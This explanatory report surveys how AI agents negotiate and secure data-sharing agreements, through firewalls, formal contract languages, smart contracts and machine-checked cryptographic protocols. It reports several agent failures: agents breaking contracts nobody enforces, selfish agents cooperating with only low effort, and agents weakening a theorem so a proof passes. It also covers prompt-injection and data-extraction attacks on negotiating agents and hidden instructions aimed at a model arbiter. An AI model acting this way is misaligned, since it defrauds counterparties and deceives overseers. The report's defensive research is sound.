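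Meta does not report how many tasks the rule would prevent. It concedes that some useful agents will not fit the rule and that users may approve warnings blindly, as the studies of approval fatigue found.

### Messages with fixed fields

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that plans fixed in advance fail in open dialogue, where an agent has to respond to what the other side asks for, so they restrict the language that reaches the agent instead. A separate model converts each incoming message into a form with set fields, and ordinary code deletes anything that is not a permitted value. Suppose the laboratory writes that its funding is about to run out, that every other clinic has been more helpful, and that it can pay £1,500 for two counts a month. The clinic's agent would receive only a price of 1,500 and a frequency of two,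 because the form has no fields for urgency, flattery or commands. Names of companies and products would need free text, so the software replaces them with labels such as "hotel_1".

A second firewall works on the principal's own data before the agent sees it, and outsiders' messages never reach this firewall. It makes facts less specific instead of simply removing them, so a home address becomes "the Paris area". On the ConVerse benchmark, the two firewalls together reduced the success rate of attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 from 84% to 10%, and of attempts to manipulate it from 60% to 3%. The agent's plans were as good as before or better. Two of the researchers also built ConVerse, so an independent test with attackers who know the design would be useful.

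Fixed fields can also prevent a downgrade. If the field for the computation method accepts only methods that meet the clinic's minimum, the laboratory's agent cannot propose exchanging hashed numbers. But a laboratory can still enter a false list size or pretend that £1,500 is its limit. The checking code catches stray text from the converting model, but if an attacker had fooled that model, it could still enter a wrong price within the permitted range. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the code catches whatever the model gets wrong.

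The form also limits which deals the parties can discover. Abdelnabi and colleagues have a model derive the fields from earlier honest conversations, so a new kind of deal will have no field. If the clinic's form had been based on ordinary data-sharing agreements, it would have discarded the laboratory's suggestion of a secure computation, the only method that both sides' policies allowed. The clinic could store discarded text for its manager to read later, and add a field if the idea is good. This would expose the manager to the laboratory's persuasion, though with more time to think and no obligation to reply.

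## Writing the agreement in a formal language

Once the clinic's agent and the laboratory's agent have settled their terms, they need a version that both sides' software will carry out the same way. Suppose they agree that "the laboratory will pay £2,000 a month for a count of shared patients, based on a list signed by the sponsor." Two honest people could still disagree about what that sentence requires.

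| Term | Question the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| Roles | Who counts as the sponsor if another company takes over the trial? |
| Order | Does the laboratory pay before or after it receives the count? |
| Information | Does the clinic also learn the total? |
| Payment | Does the laboratory owe the fee if the clinic withholds a total below ten? |
| Exit | Can either side stop after one month? |
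| Remedy | What does the clinic owe if a count turns out to be wrong? |

Companies leave similar gaps in their contracts and rely on custom, goodwill and, if those fail, a judge. Agents that have never dealt with each other have little custom to rely on, and a dispute over £2,000 would rarely justify going to court. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreements in ordinary language are too ambiguous and too hard to enforce for agents that don't trust each other. It proposes ending each negotiation with a formal protocol that software can analyze and run.

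### Earlier languages for agents

Researchers began designing formal languages for agents long before language models. In the Contract Net protocol of 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards the work. The programs belonged to one system and shared a goal, so none had a reason to submit a false bid. *LLM-X* (2026) reuses Contract Net's message types, such as calls for proposals and offers, for personal agents built on language models.

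In the late 1990s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardized message types such as "inform", "request" and "propose". FIPA defined their meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For instance, an agent should send "inform" only if it believes the statement. An outsider cannot check what a program believes, so these definitions offer little protection against an agent that lies.

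Commitment-based protocols avoid this problem by recording what each party owes. A commitment names a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. For example, if the laboratory pays £2,000, the clinic will deliver a count. Anyone who can see the payment and the count can tell whether the clinic has kept its commitment, whatever its agent believed. These protocols allow for selfish participants, but something else has to make them keep their commitments. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that these systems often need experts to translate contracts into logic.

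### One program for both sides

Commitments specify what the parties owe, while a choreography also specifies each message and the order in which messages are sent. In the usual teaching example, a buyer has a title in mind and a budget, and a bookseller sets the price. The first column below is the choreography, and the other two are the programs that a compiler derives from it in a step called endpoint projection.

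| Choreography | Buyer's program | Seller's program |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends the title | Send the title | Wait for the title |
| The seller looks up the price | | Look up the price |
| The seller sends the price | Wait for the price | Send the price |
| The buyer announces whether the price is below her budget | Compare the two and send yes or no | Wait for yes or no |
| If yes, they exchange the book and the money | Wait for the book, then send the money | Send the book, then wait for the money |

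The budget appears only in the buyer's program, so the seller learns the buyer's answer but not her budget. Because every send has a matching receive, the two programs cannot deadlock.

The guarantee assumes that both parties run their programs faithfully. In the last step, the seller hands over the book before receiving any money, so a dishonest buyer could keep it without paying. The choreography also gives neither party a reason to take part, a problem that Gopinathan and colleagues at the Basis Research Institute in New York set out to solve.

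### Choices, values and outside facts

Their language, Pact, adds three constructs to an ordinary choreography. The bookseller protocol then has seven steps.

| Pact code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `book.quality <- world.choose(float)` | Something outside the parties' control determines the book's quality, expressed as a number |
| `buyer.values(book.quality)` | The buyer cares about quality |
| `send(title, seller)` | The buyer sends the title |
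| `price = seller.choose(float)` | The seller chooses any price |
| `send(price, buyer)` | The seller sends the price |
| `if broadcast(buyer.choose(bool))` | The buyer chooses yes or no and announces it |
| `then exchange(buyer, seller, book, price)` | If the answer is yes, they exchange the book and the money |

The `choose` construct marks a decision that belongs to one party. In the ordinary version, the seller looked up a price and the buyer accepted anything below her budget. A real seller might charge an eager buyer more, and a real buyer might refuse a poor deal she could afford.

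A party uses the `values` construct to declare what it cares about, but not how much. Parties have reason to hide the amount, like the bidder in the earlier auction who claimed a low value. The declaration still helps the other side propose something acceptable. If the buyer declared no interest in the book, the seller might propose a protocol in which the buyer pays but receives nothing. The seller needs no `values` declaration because Pact assumes that everyone values money.

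The "world" stands for facts that neither party chooses. Each party supplies its own estimate of how likely each possibility is. In a Pact version of the clinic's agreement, the number of shared patients would be part of the world, the clinic would choose the price, and the laboratory would declare that it values the total.

### Solving the game

With these additions, the protocol describes a game in the mathematical sense. It specifies the players, the moves available to them and what each player knows when choosing a move. Once a party adds its beliefs about payoffs and outside facts, it can calculate whether taking part is worthwhile and which moves to make.

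The calculation is circular, because the best price depends on what the buyer will accept, and what she should accept depends on how the seller sets prices. Suppose half of all books are good, and a good book is worth £30 to the buyer and a bad one nothing. If sellers charge £20 for 80% of good books and 20% of bad ones, a book priced at £20 has an 80% chance of being good. It is worth £24 to her on average, so she should buy it. But a seller who expects this will charge £20 for every book. She then learns nothing from the price, the average value falls to £15, and she should refuse.

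Gopinathan and colleagues wrote a solver that follows this reasoning for a limited number of rounds. It produces a policy, which for the buyer is the probability of accepting each price. With no rounds of reasoning about the seller, the simulated buyer treats a high price as strong evidence of quality. The seller anticipates this and charges high prices for both good and bad books. With more rounds, the buyer treats a high price as weaker evidence of quality. The result resembles the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot judge quality become wary of every seller.

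Pact is a prototype embedded in Python, and Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They have not yet formally defined what Pact programs mean or proved that the derived games match them. They also plan tools to check whether parties benefit from being honest in a given protocol, to find equilibria, and to design protocols automatically. For now, the clinic could use Pact to explore a proposed agreement, but could not treat the solver's advice as proof that the agreement is in its interest. The advice also depends on the beliefs the clinic enters about the laboratory.

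### Agreements that run as code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically and no single party can change. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview about a project the agency funded, Samuele Marro describes agents that negotiate agreements, write them as code and deploy them as smart contracts. Marro had earlier worked on Agora, a protocol for communication between agents. He says he found that the simplest way to make agents communicate efficiently was to let them work out a method themselves, which led him to ask whether they could also communicate precisely and securely.

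The interview includes no results, but Marro's team has published experiments on enforced contracts in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026). The agents discussed terms in English and voted on them, and a separate coding agent then wrote the contract as a Python program. The programs ran in an isolated environment rather than on a blockchain, so the experiments test how agents write and respond to enforced code, but not whether a blockchain can enforce it.

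One set of tests used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Huang and colleagues added an effort level, high or low, that was hidden from the contract. The table shows how often players reached the best joint outcome, averaged over five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | English contract, not enforced | Code contract, enforced |
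|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| No instruction either way | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximize the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Agents with no particular instruction did about as well with an unenforced promise as with enforced code. Enforcement made a large difference only for agents told to be selfish, but an agent dealing with a stranger has to plan for the stranger being selfish. With enforcement, the selfish agents cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best outcome in only about 40%, because many switched to low effort. In the ordinary game, which has no hidden effort, the remaining shortfall was 16 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

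Other tests also found that agents often break agreements that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) had agents negotiate a catering supply contract and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and delivery losses. Agents with cooperative partners broke the contract in 16% to 90% of runs, and easier terms did not stop them. Instructions not to defect, or incentives such as penalties, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

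Wyse and colleagues compared code with English more directly. In their game, two players cross a board and need tokens from each other to enter some squares. On boards where neither could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a contract that ran as code. With an English contract, which a language model interpreted at each move, both reached it in 46% of games.

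The English contracts covered about as many squares as the code contracts, but players with English contracts proposed about half as many further deals during the game, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed. The study used six older or smaller models, each playing against a copy of itself, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer agents. The code contracts were also simple records of which player would pay for which square. A contract for careful medical record-keeping would be much harder to write in code.

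Code is also useful when several parties must commit together. Suppose the clinic will sign only if the trial's sponsor signs, and the sponsor will sign only if the clinic does. *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* (Duffie and Wang, 2026) analyzes a procedure in which each firm "greenlights" its own terms, and the contract becomes binding only when all the firms have done so. In the paper's model, firms that bargain rationally agree immediately on efficient terms.

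### When the code and the English differ

Huang and colleagues' coding agent could misread the agreement. They thought its programs generally looked good but did not measure how faithfully it translated the English. As a safeguard, Wyse and colleagues showed both players the structured contract and required them to accept it before it took effect. A principal who reads only the English would still depend on an agent to spot any difference between the English and the contract.

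The parties can decide in advance whether the text or the code prevails. In a Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg described in 2004, the human-language text is binding and the code is meant to implement it, so a court settles disputes by reading the text. If the program charged the laboratory twice in one month, for example, the laboratory could reclaim the second payment even though the code ran as written. If the parties had instead agreed that the code is the contract, the laboratory would have a much weaker claim.

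### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Even a perfect translation can only include what the parties thought to write down. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some relevant situations uncovered or treats different situations alike. Suppose the contract requires the clinic to deliver each total within 24 hours, which normally suits both sides. If the clinic finds thousands of duplicates in its records, both sides would prefer it to take three days and correct them. The contract could allow a delay "when necessary", but the clinic could then claim necessity whenever its staff were busy, and the laboratory couldn't check the claim.

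Huang and colleagues formalize this argument. A contract's language divides possible situations into groups that the contract can distinguish. They call a group incontractible if no single set of actions is best in every situation it contains. The clinic's normal days and its days with duplicate records form such a group if the contract cannot distinguish them. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no contract in that language can always lead self-interested agents to the best joint outcome.

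The theorem's main condition is that, under any contract, there are some situations where self-interested agents would not settle on the best outcome. Some loss follows almost immediately from that condition. The theorem therefore shows when contracts must fall short, but not how often real contracts meet the condition. Huang and colleagues argue that complete contracts are unrealistic, which is plausible for a long research partnership but less so for a single count of shared patients.

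As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose building agents that give weight to the other side's welfare. In their tests, agents told to maximize the group's total nearly always reached the best outcome, with or without a contract. But they acknowledge that a selfish agent can exploit such partners. A principal also has reason to object, since an agent that gave equal weight to the laboratory's welfare might reveal the clinic's lowest price. The principal would need to approve limits on how much weight its agent gives the other side.

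Agents can make a contract less incomplete by adding clauses for foreseeable problems, but in Sajja and Zimmermann's tests they did so only when prompted. In one high-uncertainty setting, only three of nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. A principal could prompt its agent with a checklist of contingencies.

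A contract needs to allow for failures that are nobody's fault. Sajja and Zimmermann model a contract as a test of everything that happened, with a result of 1 if the parties kept the terms and 0 if they did not. The parties' plans comply if the result will be 1 with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If *ε* is 0.05, a supplier whose plan delivers in full 96% of the time complies, even in a week when it falls short. However, the customer cannot see the plan and cannot tell from one bad week whether it complied.

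### Standards that need judgment

Many contracts deal with unforeseen events through open standards, such as a duty to make a "reasonable effort". The parties don't have to list every case, because a judge can decide later what was reasonable. Ordinary code computes a result from the data it receives and cannot investigate the circumstances as a judge would. *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory* (Bushansky, 2026) quotes an earlier article's point that automatic enforcement removes some of the flexibility of traditional contracts.

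The parties could replace the standard with a measurable one, such as three attempts to match each record. The clinic might then make three careless attempts, just as the selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated with low effort.

Alternatively, the code could refer the question to an arbiter. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) does this in a sample contract between a family and a travel agency. Most of its terms are formal. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Since a hotel's quality can't be reduced to a formula, both sides choose a language model and a prompt at signing, and the model's rating counts as the truth. The software records each rating, so the agency cannot keep asking until it gets a better one.

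A model can decide disputes quickly and cheaply enough to be used for small ones. But the agency could submit flattering photographs or hide instructions in a review, and a mistaken rating would be as binding as a correct one. A human arbiter can ask questions and notice that something is odd, but costs more and takes longer. The parties could let a model decide small disputes and allow an appeal to a person when the sum in dispute is above a set amount.

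Either kind of arbiter adds uncertainty before any dispute begins. According to a contract scholar's research page at Bar-Ilan University, a party's duty is effectively whatever a court later decides it was, which can change how willing people are to perform or breach. If the clinic cannot predict what an arbiter will consider reasonable, it may check more or less than the laboratory wants. The parties can reduce this uncertainty by attaching examples to the contract, such as "a three-day delay to remove duplicate records is reasonable".

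### Changing the terms later

The parties can also agree in advance to renegotiate when circumstances change, which agents may not do without a reminder. Huang and colleagues also tested a game in which agents fished from a shared pond and could agree on limits. When the fish regrew at a predictable rate, enforced code contracts reduced the total catch compared with no contract, while unenforced agreements in English increased it. The agents had often set limits far below what the pond could sustain, yet they renegotiated in only 12.2% of rounds in which a demonstrably inefficient code contract was in force. A clause could reopen the terms on a fixed date, or after a defined event such as a new sponsor, even if no agent had noticed a problem.

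Renegotiation creates a risk that economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose the clinic spends £5,000 preparing to provide 12 monthly counts at £2,000 each, and each count costs it £1,000. It expects to gain £7,000 over the year. After the clinic has spent the £5,000, the laboratory demands a new price of £1,200 per count. The clinic now earns £2,400 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so it may accept, even though it will lose £2,600 overall. The clinic would not have signed the agreement if it had expected this demand.

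A renegotiation clause should therefore specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old price stays in force for the rest of the year, and something obliges the laboratory to keep paying it, the laboratory's demand carries little weight. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract has a simpler exit. The agency's €300 fee stays in escrow until the family has a visa and hotel bookings for all three nights. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the family still lacks any of these after 30 days, the money goes back to the family. Neither side has to argue about fault. But an agency that did everything correctly would earn nothing if the consulate refused the visa, so it would have to allow for that risk in its fee.

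## Generating a secure protocol from the agreed terms

Simple code can manage a travel agency's escrow account because both sides are allowed to see the money. The clinic's main term is harder to automate because the laboratory must learn a total and nothing else. Neither side can run a program that reads both lists, since whoever controls the machine could read them too. The parties need a protocol that produces the total while each list stays with its owner.

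Generating a protocol starts with defining the ideal functionality, which is the job a perfectly trusted go-between would do. The next steps are a protocol with a security proof and then working code. ARIA wants agents to set up private exchanges of health data this way "in seconds rather than days".

### Counting shared patients without sharing lists

In its simplest form, the ideal functionality gives the laboratory the number of people on both lists. A count-only private set intersection computes that number without a go-between. One well-known version uses the fact that raising a number to the power 5 and then to the power 3 gives the same result as raising it to the power 3 and then to the power 5.

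Both sides first hash their patient numbers. Suppose the clinic's three patients hash to 3, 4 and 9, and the laboratory's two participants hash to 4 and 8. The clinic picks 3 as its secret exponent, and the laboratory picks 5. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, 8⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16.

| Step | Start | Result |
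|---|---|---|
| The laboratory raises its hashes to the power 5 and sends them | 4, 8 | 12, 16 |
| The clinic raises these to the power 3, shuffles them and returns them | 12, 16 | 2, 3 |
| The clinic raises its own hashes to the power 3 and sends them | 3, 4, 9 | 4, 18, 16 |
| The laboratory raises the clinic's values to the power 5 | 4, 18, 16 | 12, 3, 6 |

The laboratory compares its final values, 12, 3 and 6, with the clinic's reply, 2 and 3. Only 3 is in both, so the lists share one person. Because the clinic shuffled its reply, the laboratory does not know whether the 3 came from 12 or 16, and cannot tell which participant is the clinic's patient.

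Unlike plain hashes, the clinic's values also depend on its secret exponent, so the laboratory cannot find them by hashing every possible patient number.

With numbers this small, though, the laboratory could find the exponent by trial and error. It has ten to try before the powers start to repeat, and only the exponent 3 turns 12 and 16 into the two numbers it received. It would then know that the value 3 came from 12, so the participant with hash 4 is a patient. It could also undo the exponent on the clinic's values and recover 3, 4 and 9. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where the best known attacks on ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that is more than ten trillion years. A large quantum computer could find the exponent far faster, so lists that must stay secret for decades may need a different method.

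### Proving that the laboratory learns only the total

Because failing to find an attack does not prove a protocol secure, cryptographers imagine a program called a simulator. It receives only what the ideal functionality would give the laboratory, plus whatever the laboratory already knows. The simulator must generate messages that the laboratory cannot distinguish from the clinic's real ones. If it can, the laboratory could have produced such messages without contacting the clinic, so the laboratory learned nothing from the real ones beyond the total.

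In the example, the simulator is given the laboratory's two hashes, its exponent and the total of one. It might generate the reply 6 and 13, followed by the clinic's values 16, 2 and 9. The laboratory raises the last three to the power 5 and gets 6, 9 and 8, which again share one number with the reply. The laboratory could detect the fake only by noticing that no single exponent turns 12 and 16 into 6 and 13. That is easy modulo 23, but cryptographers believe it is infeasible in a suitable large group. The proof shows that anyone who could tell the real messages from the fake ones could also solve this problem, known as decisional Diffie-Hellman.

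Writing the simulator also exposes a leak. The simulator needs the number of patients, here three, as input to generate the right number of values. The real protocol therefore reveals the size of the clinic's list, which the ideal functionality did not. The designer can either permit this or have the clinic pad its list to a fixed size with dummy entries.

Agents will run many protocols at once, and one may reveal something that weakens another. Universal composability is a stricter form of the same test that accounts for this. *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed system for governing AI agents, uses it. The paper describes an "environment" that chooses the parties' inputs, sees the honest parties' outputs and can work with the attacker. The protocol passes if no environment can tell the real run from the ideal one.

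So far, the proof covers only an honest-but-curious laboratory. A malicious laboratory could send 12 together with its square, which is 6 modulo 23. The clinic would return 3 and 9 in some order. Since 9 is the square of 3, but 3 is not the square of 9, the laboratory would know that 3 came from 12, and the shuffle would no longer hide which participant matched. To prevent this, the clinic can require a zero-knowledge proof that the laboratory made every value by raising the hash of a different signed entry to the same secret exponent.

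### A correct protocol for the wrong specification

If the laboratory submits a list with one person on it, the total shows whether she is a patient. The protocol has still worked as specified, and a simulator can reproduce every message, because the leak is in the total itself. The mistake is in the ideal functionality, which accepts a list of any length.

A minimum of 100 names stops that request, and the sponsor's signature stops the laboratory from padding the list with invented people. But the laboratory could still compare the results of two requests. If it submits 300 names and gets a total of 41, then removes one woman and gets 40, it knows that she is a patient. Both lists meet the minimum, and the sponsor might honestly have signed both, since people do leave trials. The policy therefore also needs to limit repeated queries, for example by allowing one a month and rejecting lists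 that differ by only a few names.

Repeated totals can reveal information even when the list stays the same. If the total rises from 41 in May to 42 in June, at least one participant has become a patient. Rounding to the nearest ten would hide this change, but not a change from 44 to 45. The clinic has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that cannot be proved.

With these rules, the ideal functionality becomes longer:

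1. Take the clinic's list, and the laboratory's list with the sponsor's signature.
2. Refuse if the signature is invalid, if the laboratory's list has fewer than 100 names, if the laboratory has already had a count this month, or if the list differs from an earlier one by only a few names.
3. Count the people on both lists.
4. If the total is below ten, tell the laboratory only that. Otherwise, tell it the total rounded to the nearest ten.
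5. Tell the clinic how long the laboratory's list was.

The protocol in the table cannot carry out the fourth step because the laboratory calculates the exact total, so the clinic cannot round or withhold it. The parties could swap roles so that the clinic calculates the total and passes on the permitted answer, but then the clinic would learn the total and could misreport it. They could instead use a more general form of secure multi-party computation that applies the rule before releasing anything, but this needs more computing resources. An agent that matched the request to the nearest textbook method would have missed the one line in the policy that rules out the protocol in the table.

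### Three routes and four levels

ARIA is open to three ways of building a security reasoner, the component that does this work.

The safest option is a library of approved protocols. The agent picks one and fills in the settings, as a programmer does with an encryption library. *AgentCrypt* (2025) comes close to this approach by giving agents three fixed levels of communication, the lowest of which sends everything unencrypted. A library works well for common requests, but it may not cover a less common one, such as withholding totals below ten. The agent could combine several approved protocols, but the combination can be insecure unless their security proofs allow for composition.

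The second route is to give the agent a theorem prover, software that checks whether a protocol has a stated property. The agent can then consider protocols that nobody has approved in advance and keep those that pass the check. The third route is to train a model on protocols and proofs to design new protocols. The model could design one for an unusual agreement, but a convincing explanation from the model is not evidence that the protocol is secure.

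ARIA asks whether models need theorem provers for this task. Distrust between the parties is a good reason to include one. If the laboratory's agent designs the protocol, the clinic cannot rule out a deliberate weakness. With a machine-checkable proof, the clinic can check the protocol using its own software, without trusting the laboratory's agent, as long as someone on the clinic's side has also checked the theorem's statement.

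ARIA also describes four levels of skill. The clinic examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | What the system can do | What it could do for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security assistant | Finds information and makes suggestions for a person who decides | Suggest private set intersection to an engineer |
| 2. Security orchestrator | Plans the work and uses approved tools, but does not design protocols | Choose and run an approved counting protocol |
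| 3. Security engineer | Designs and implements complex protocols as needed | Build a version that withholds totals below ten |
| 4. Security researcher | Discovers new cryptographic building blocks and new classes of weakness | Invent a cheaper way to count |

### Searching every possible protocol

Automatic protocol design is older than language models. *On a First Step to the Automatic Generation of Security Protocols* (Perrig and Song, 2000) describes APG, a program that designed protocols for two computers to confirm each other's identity. People had found such protocols surprisingly hard to design. Perrig and Song's slides give the example of the Needham-Schroeder protocol of 1978, in which Gavin Lowe found a flaw 18 years later.

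An APG user specified the security properties, the keys each side held, and the overhead of each operation. For a smart card with a slow connection, for example, sending data would have a high overhead and encryption a low one. APG generated every protocol below an overhead limit, sorted them from lowest to highest overhead, and passed them to a checker called Athena. If none was secure, APG raised the limit and tried again. The first protocol to pass therefore had the lowest overhead of the secure protocols APG considered.

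The main difficulty was the number of candidates. Perrig and Song estimated that the first message alone could be any of about 1,000 fairly simple messages, or about 8 million if somewhat more complex ones were allowed. Three rounds with 1,000 choices each give a billion protocols, which would take over a year to check at 20 a second. APG therefore tried two quick attacks on each candidate, impersonating one of the parties and replaying old messages, which eliminated 98% of candidates before Athena checked them. APG also ignored different orderings of the parts of a message, though Perrig and Song acknowledge that this could make it miss a correct protocol.

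In one experiment, APG found protocols simpler than the published international standards. *AGVI* (Song, Perrig and Phan) extended the approach to produce an implementation as well. *A Search-based Approach to the Automated Design of Security Protocols* (Hao, Clark and Jacob, 2004) treats design as an optimization problem instead of listing every candidate. But APG built messages only from names, random numbers, keys and encryption, with no exponents to combine, so it could not have found the clinic's counting protocol however long it ran.

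### What the provers check

Today's provers differ in how they represent an attacker. Tamarin and ProVerif use a symbolic model, in which the attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay, drop and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. A Tamarin user writes the protocol as a set of rules and each security property as a logical statement called a lemma, such as "the attacker never learns a value marked secret". Tamarin then tries to prove the lemma or find an attack. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng et al., 2026) notes that researchers have used Tamarin to analyze TLS 1.3, 5G authentication and contactless card payments, and to find attacks on deployed protocols.

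These tools treat cryptography as perfect, so they cannot be used to calculate how likely an attack is to succeed. The argument about the simulator needs that probability, because it must show that the laboratory has almost no chance of telling real messages from fake ones. Such arguments can be written in EasyCrypt, usually as a series of games between the protocol and an attacker with limited computing power. For the clinic, the first game would use the real messages and the last would use the simulator's fake ones. Each step from one game to the next changes one thing, and the proof limits how much that change could help the attacker. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) calls such proofs "notoriously error-prone" when people write them by hand.

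The disadvantage of EasyCrypt is that its users have to spell out every step. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that proofs for new standards in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, have occupied more than ten experts for one or two years. CryptoVerif, a third kind of tool, automates more of this work but has a fixed set of proof steps, so it may not be able to handle an argument that needs a new kind of step.

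### How well models do this work

In 2024, the CryptoFormalEval benchmark tested whether language models could find flaws in protocols already written out message by message. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking challenges and 30 proofs. The best models matched or beat human experts at recalling concepts, exploiting common weaknesses and writing routine proofs.

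Formal languages were harder for models. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in the languages of seven provers. Most did well at explaining existing code and filling in missing parts, but had trouble writing, translating or repairing a complete description. Claude 3.5 had the highest overall score, 48.7 out of 100. That model is several generations old, so the result is better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what models can do now.

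Xiao and colleagues tested newer models on a full translation from prose to Tamarin. Their system, MASTA, divides the work among three agents. The Architect writes the protocol's rules, the Auditor writes the lemmas, and the Arbiter reads Tamarin's results and assigns the fixes. The tests used ten protocols and 139 variants of them, 38 with a planted flaw. The table gives scores out of 100.

| System and model | Lemmas identical in structure to an expert's | Tamarin's results the same as for an expert's version | Planted flaws exposed |
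|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA, Qwen 3.5-plus | 70 | 57 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 64 | 59 | 75 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 59 | 53 | 96 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5-plus | 43 | 53 | 87 |

MASTA exposed every flaw, but the last column does not penalize false alarms, and a faulty description of a protocol can easily make a lemma fail. Less encouragingly for the clinic, nearly a third of MASTA's lemmas differed from the expert's, even though the agents had a template to follow. The protocols were also fairly easy, since Tamarin could check each one within ten minutes, and the models may have seen public versions of some of them in training. The division of labour seemed to matter, since MASTA exposed no flaws without the Arbiter in a smaller test on five protocols.

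The strongest result is Ma and colleagues' ShannonProver, which uses AI agents to prove a theorem about an EasyCrypt specification. An expert writes both the specification and the theorem. One agent breaks the theorem into intermediate games and smaller lemmas. Other agents try to prove the lemmas, and report back when one seems too hard or badly stated. EasyCrypt checks every step, so a model's mistake can't make a false theorem pass, though it can waste time.

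For ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used in TLS, Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts a few person-months. ShannonProver completed a proof in five hours for about $420, reworking about a fifth of the lemmas along the way. Without ShannonProver's extra machinery, Claude Opus 5 took eight hours and the earlier Opus 4.8 failed, so much of the skill seems to come from the newest models themselves. The extra machinery helps most with hard lemmas. In tests with Opus 4.8, a single line of attack solved 67% of them, and starting new attempts from earlier points in the proof raised this to 90%.

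Experts had already proved this scheme secure, so the agents were looking for a proof that was known to exist. A newly generated protocol might have no proof, and if the agents failed after hours of trying, nobody would know whether the protocol was flawed or the agents had missed a proof. Five hours and $420 are reasonable for a protocol that thousands of clinics will reuse, but not for a single count worth £2,000 that agents hope to arrange in seconds. For now, it makes more sense for agents to prove new protocols in advance and add them to an approved library.

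On ARIA's scale, ShannonProver does one of a security engineer's hardest tasks, but an expert still decides what to prove. None of these studies tested an agent that turned two parties' agreed terms into working code. ARIA opened a new round of applications on 4 September 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The topics include the foundations of "generative security", ARIA's name for agents that create their own security protocols.

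### What a prover cannot decide

A prover may never reach an answer. No method can decide, for every protocol, whether it stays secure over an unlimited number of runs, so some searches go on until someone stops them. Perrig and Song had this problem with Athena and noted that a user could force an answer by limiting the number of simultaneous runs, but this leaves attacks that need more runs unexamined. Li and colleagues collected 3,590 formal descriptions of protocols, mostly from public repositories, and ran each in the prover it was written for. About half produced a verdict, 27% produced an error and 22% ran out of time. Some of the files were probably unfinished or out of date, but the figures suggest that an agent needs a plan for when it gets no answer. For the clinic, the sensible plan is to refuse the protocol.

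A prover can also return "proved" for a protocol that does nothing. If an agent makes a mistake in the rules and the laboratory's first message never arrives, nobody sends a secret, so the attacker never learns one and every secrecy lemma is true. To guard against this, MASTA uses Tamarin to check after each new rule whether an honest run can still finish. Its scoring also gives less credit for a proof much shorter than the expert's, which may be a sign of the same problem.

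A prover also cannot check whether a lemma expresses what the clinic's manager wanted. Even comparing two lemmas cannot be automated in general, so Xiao and colleagues made agents follow a template and then compared the structure of what they wrote. An agent trying to finish a proof could also weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove. Ma and colleagues prevented this by locking the definitions and the final theorem before the agents started. The clinic could lock its ideal functionality in the same way, after its manager has tested it on concrete cases such as a one-person list or the same list with one name removed.

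### From proof to code

A proof describes a protocol on paper, and the running program may differ from that protocol in ways that matter. In 2017, researchers published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks, although others had formally proved its opening message exchange secure. The proof did not cover when a device installs its new key. By replaying a message, an attacker could make a device reinstall the key and reset a counter whose values must never repeat.

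The clinic's protocol leaves room for similar mistakes. The proof treats the clinic's values as a set, which has no order, but a program has to send them in some order. In the example, the clinic sent 4, 18 and 16 in the same order as its list, so the laboratory could see that the match was the second patient. In a list of 8,000 patients sorted by surname, the position of a match would give a good idea of the person's name. The program should shuffle these values as well as its reply.

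The proof also assumes that both sides choose new exponents for every count. A programmer might save the clinic's exponent to avoid repeating work. Suppose the laboratory also keeps its own exponent and submits a second list that shares only one participant with the first. One number will appear in both of the clinic's replies, and it must belong to that participant. The laboratory can then check whether that person is a patient, which the shuffle was meant to hide.

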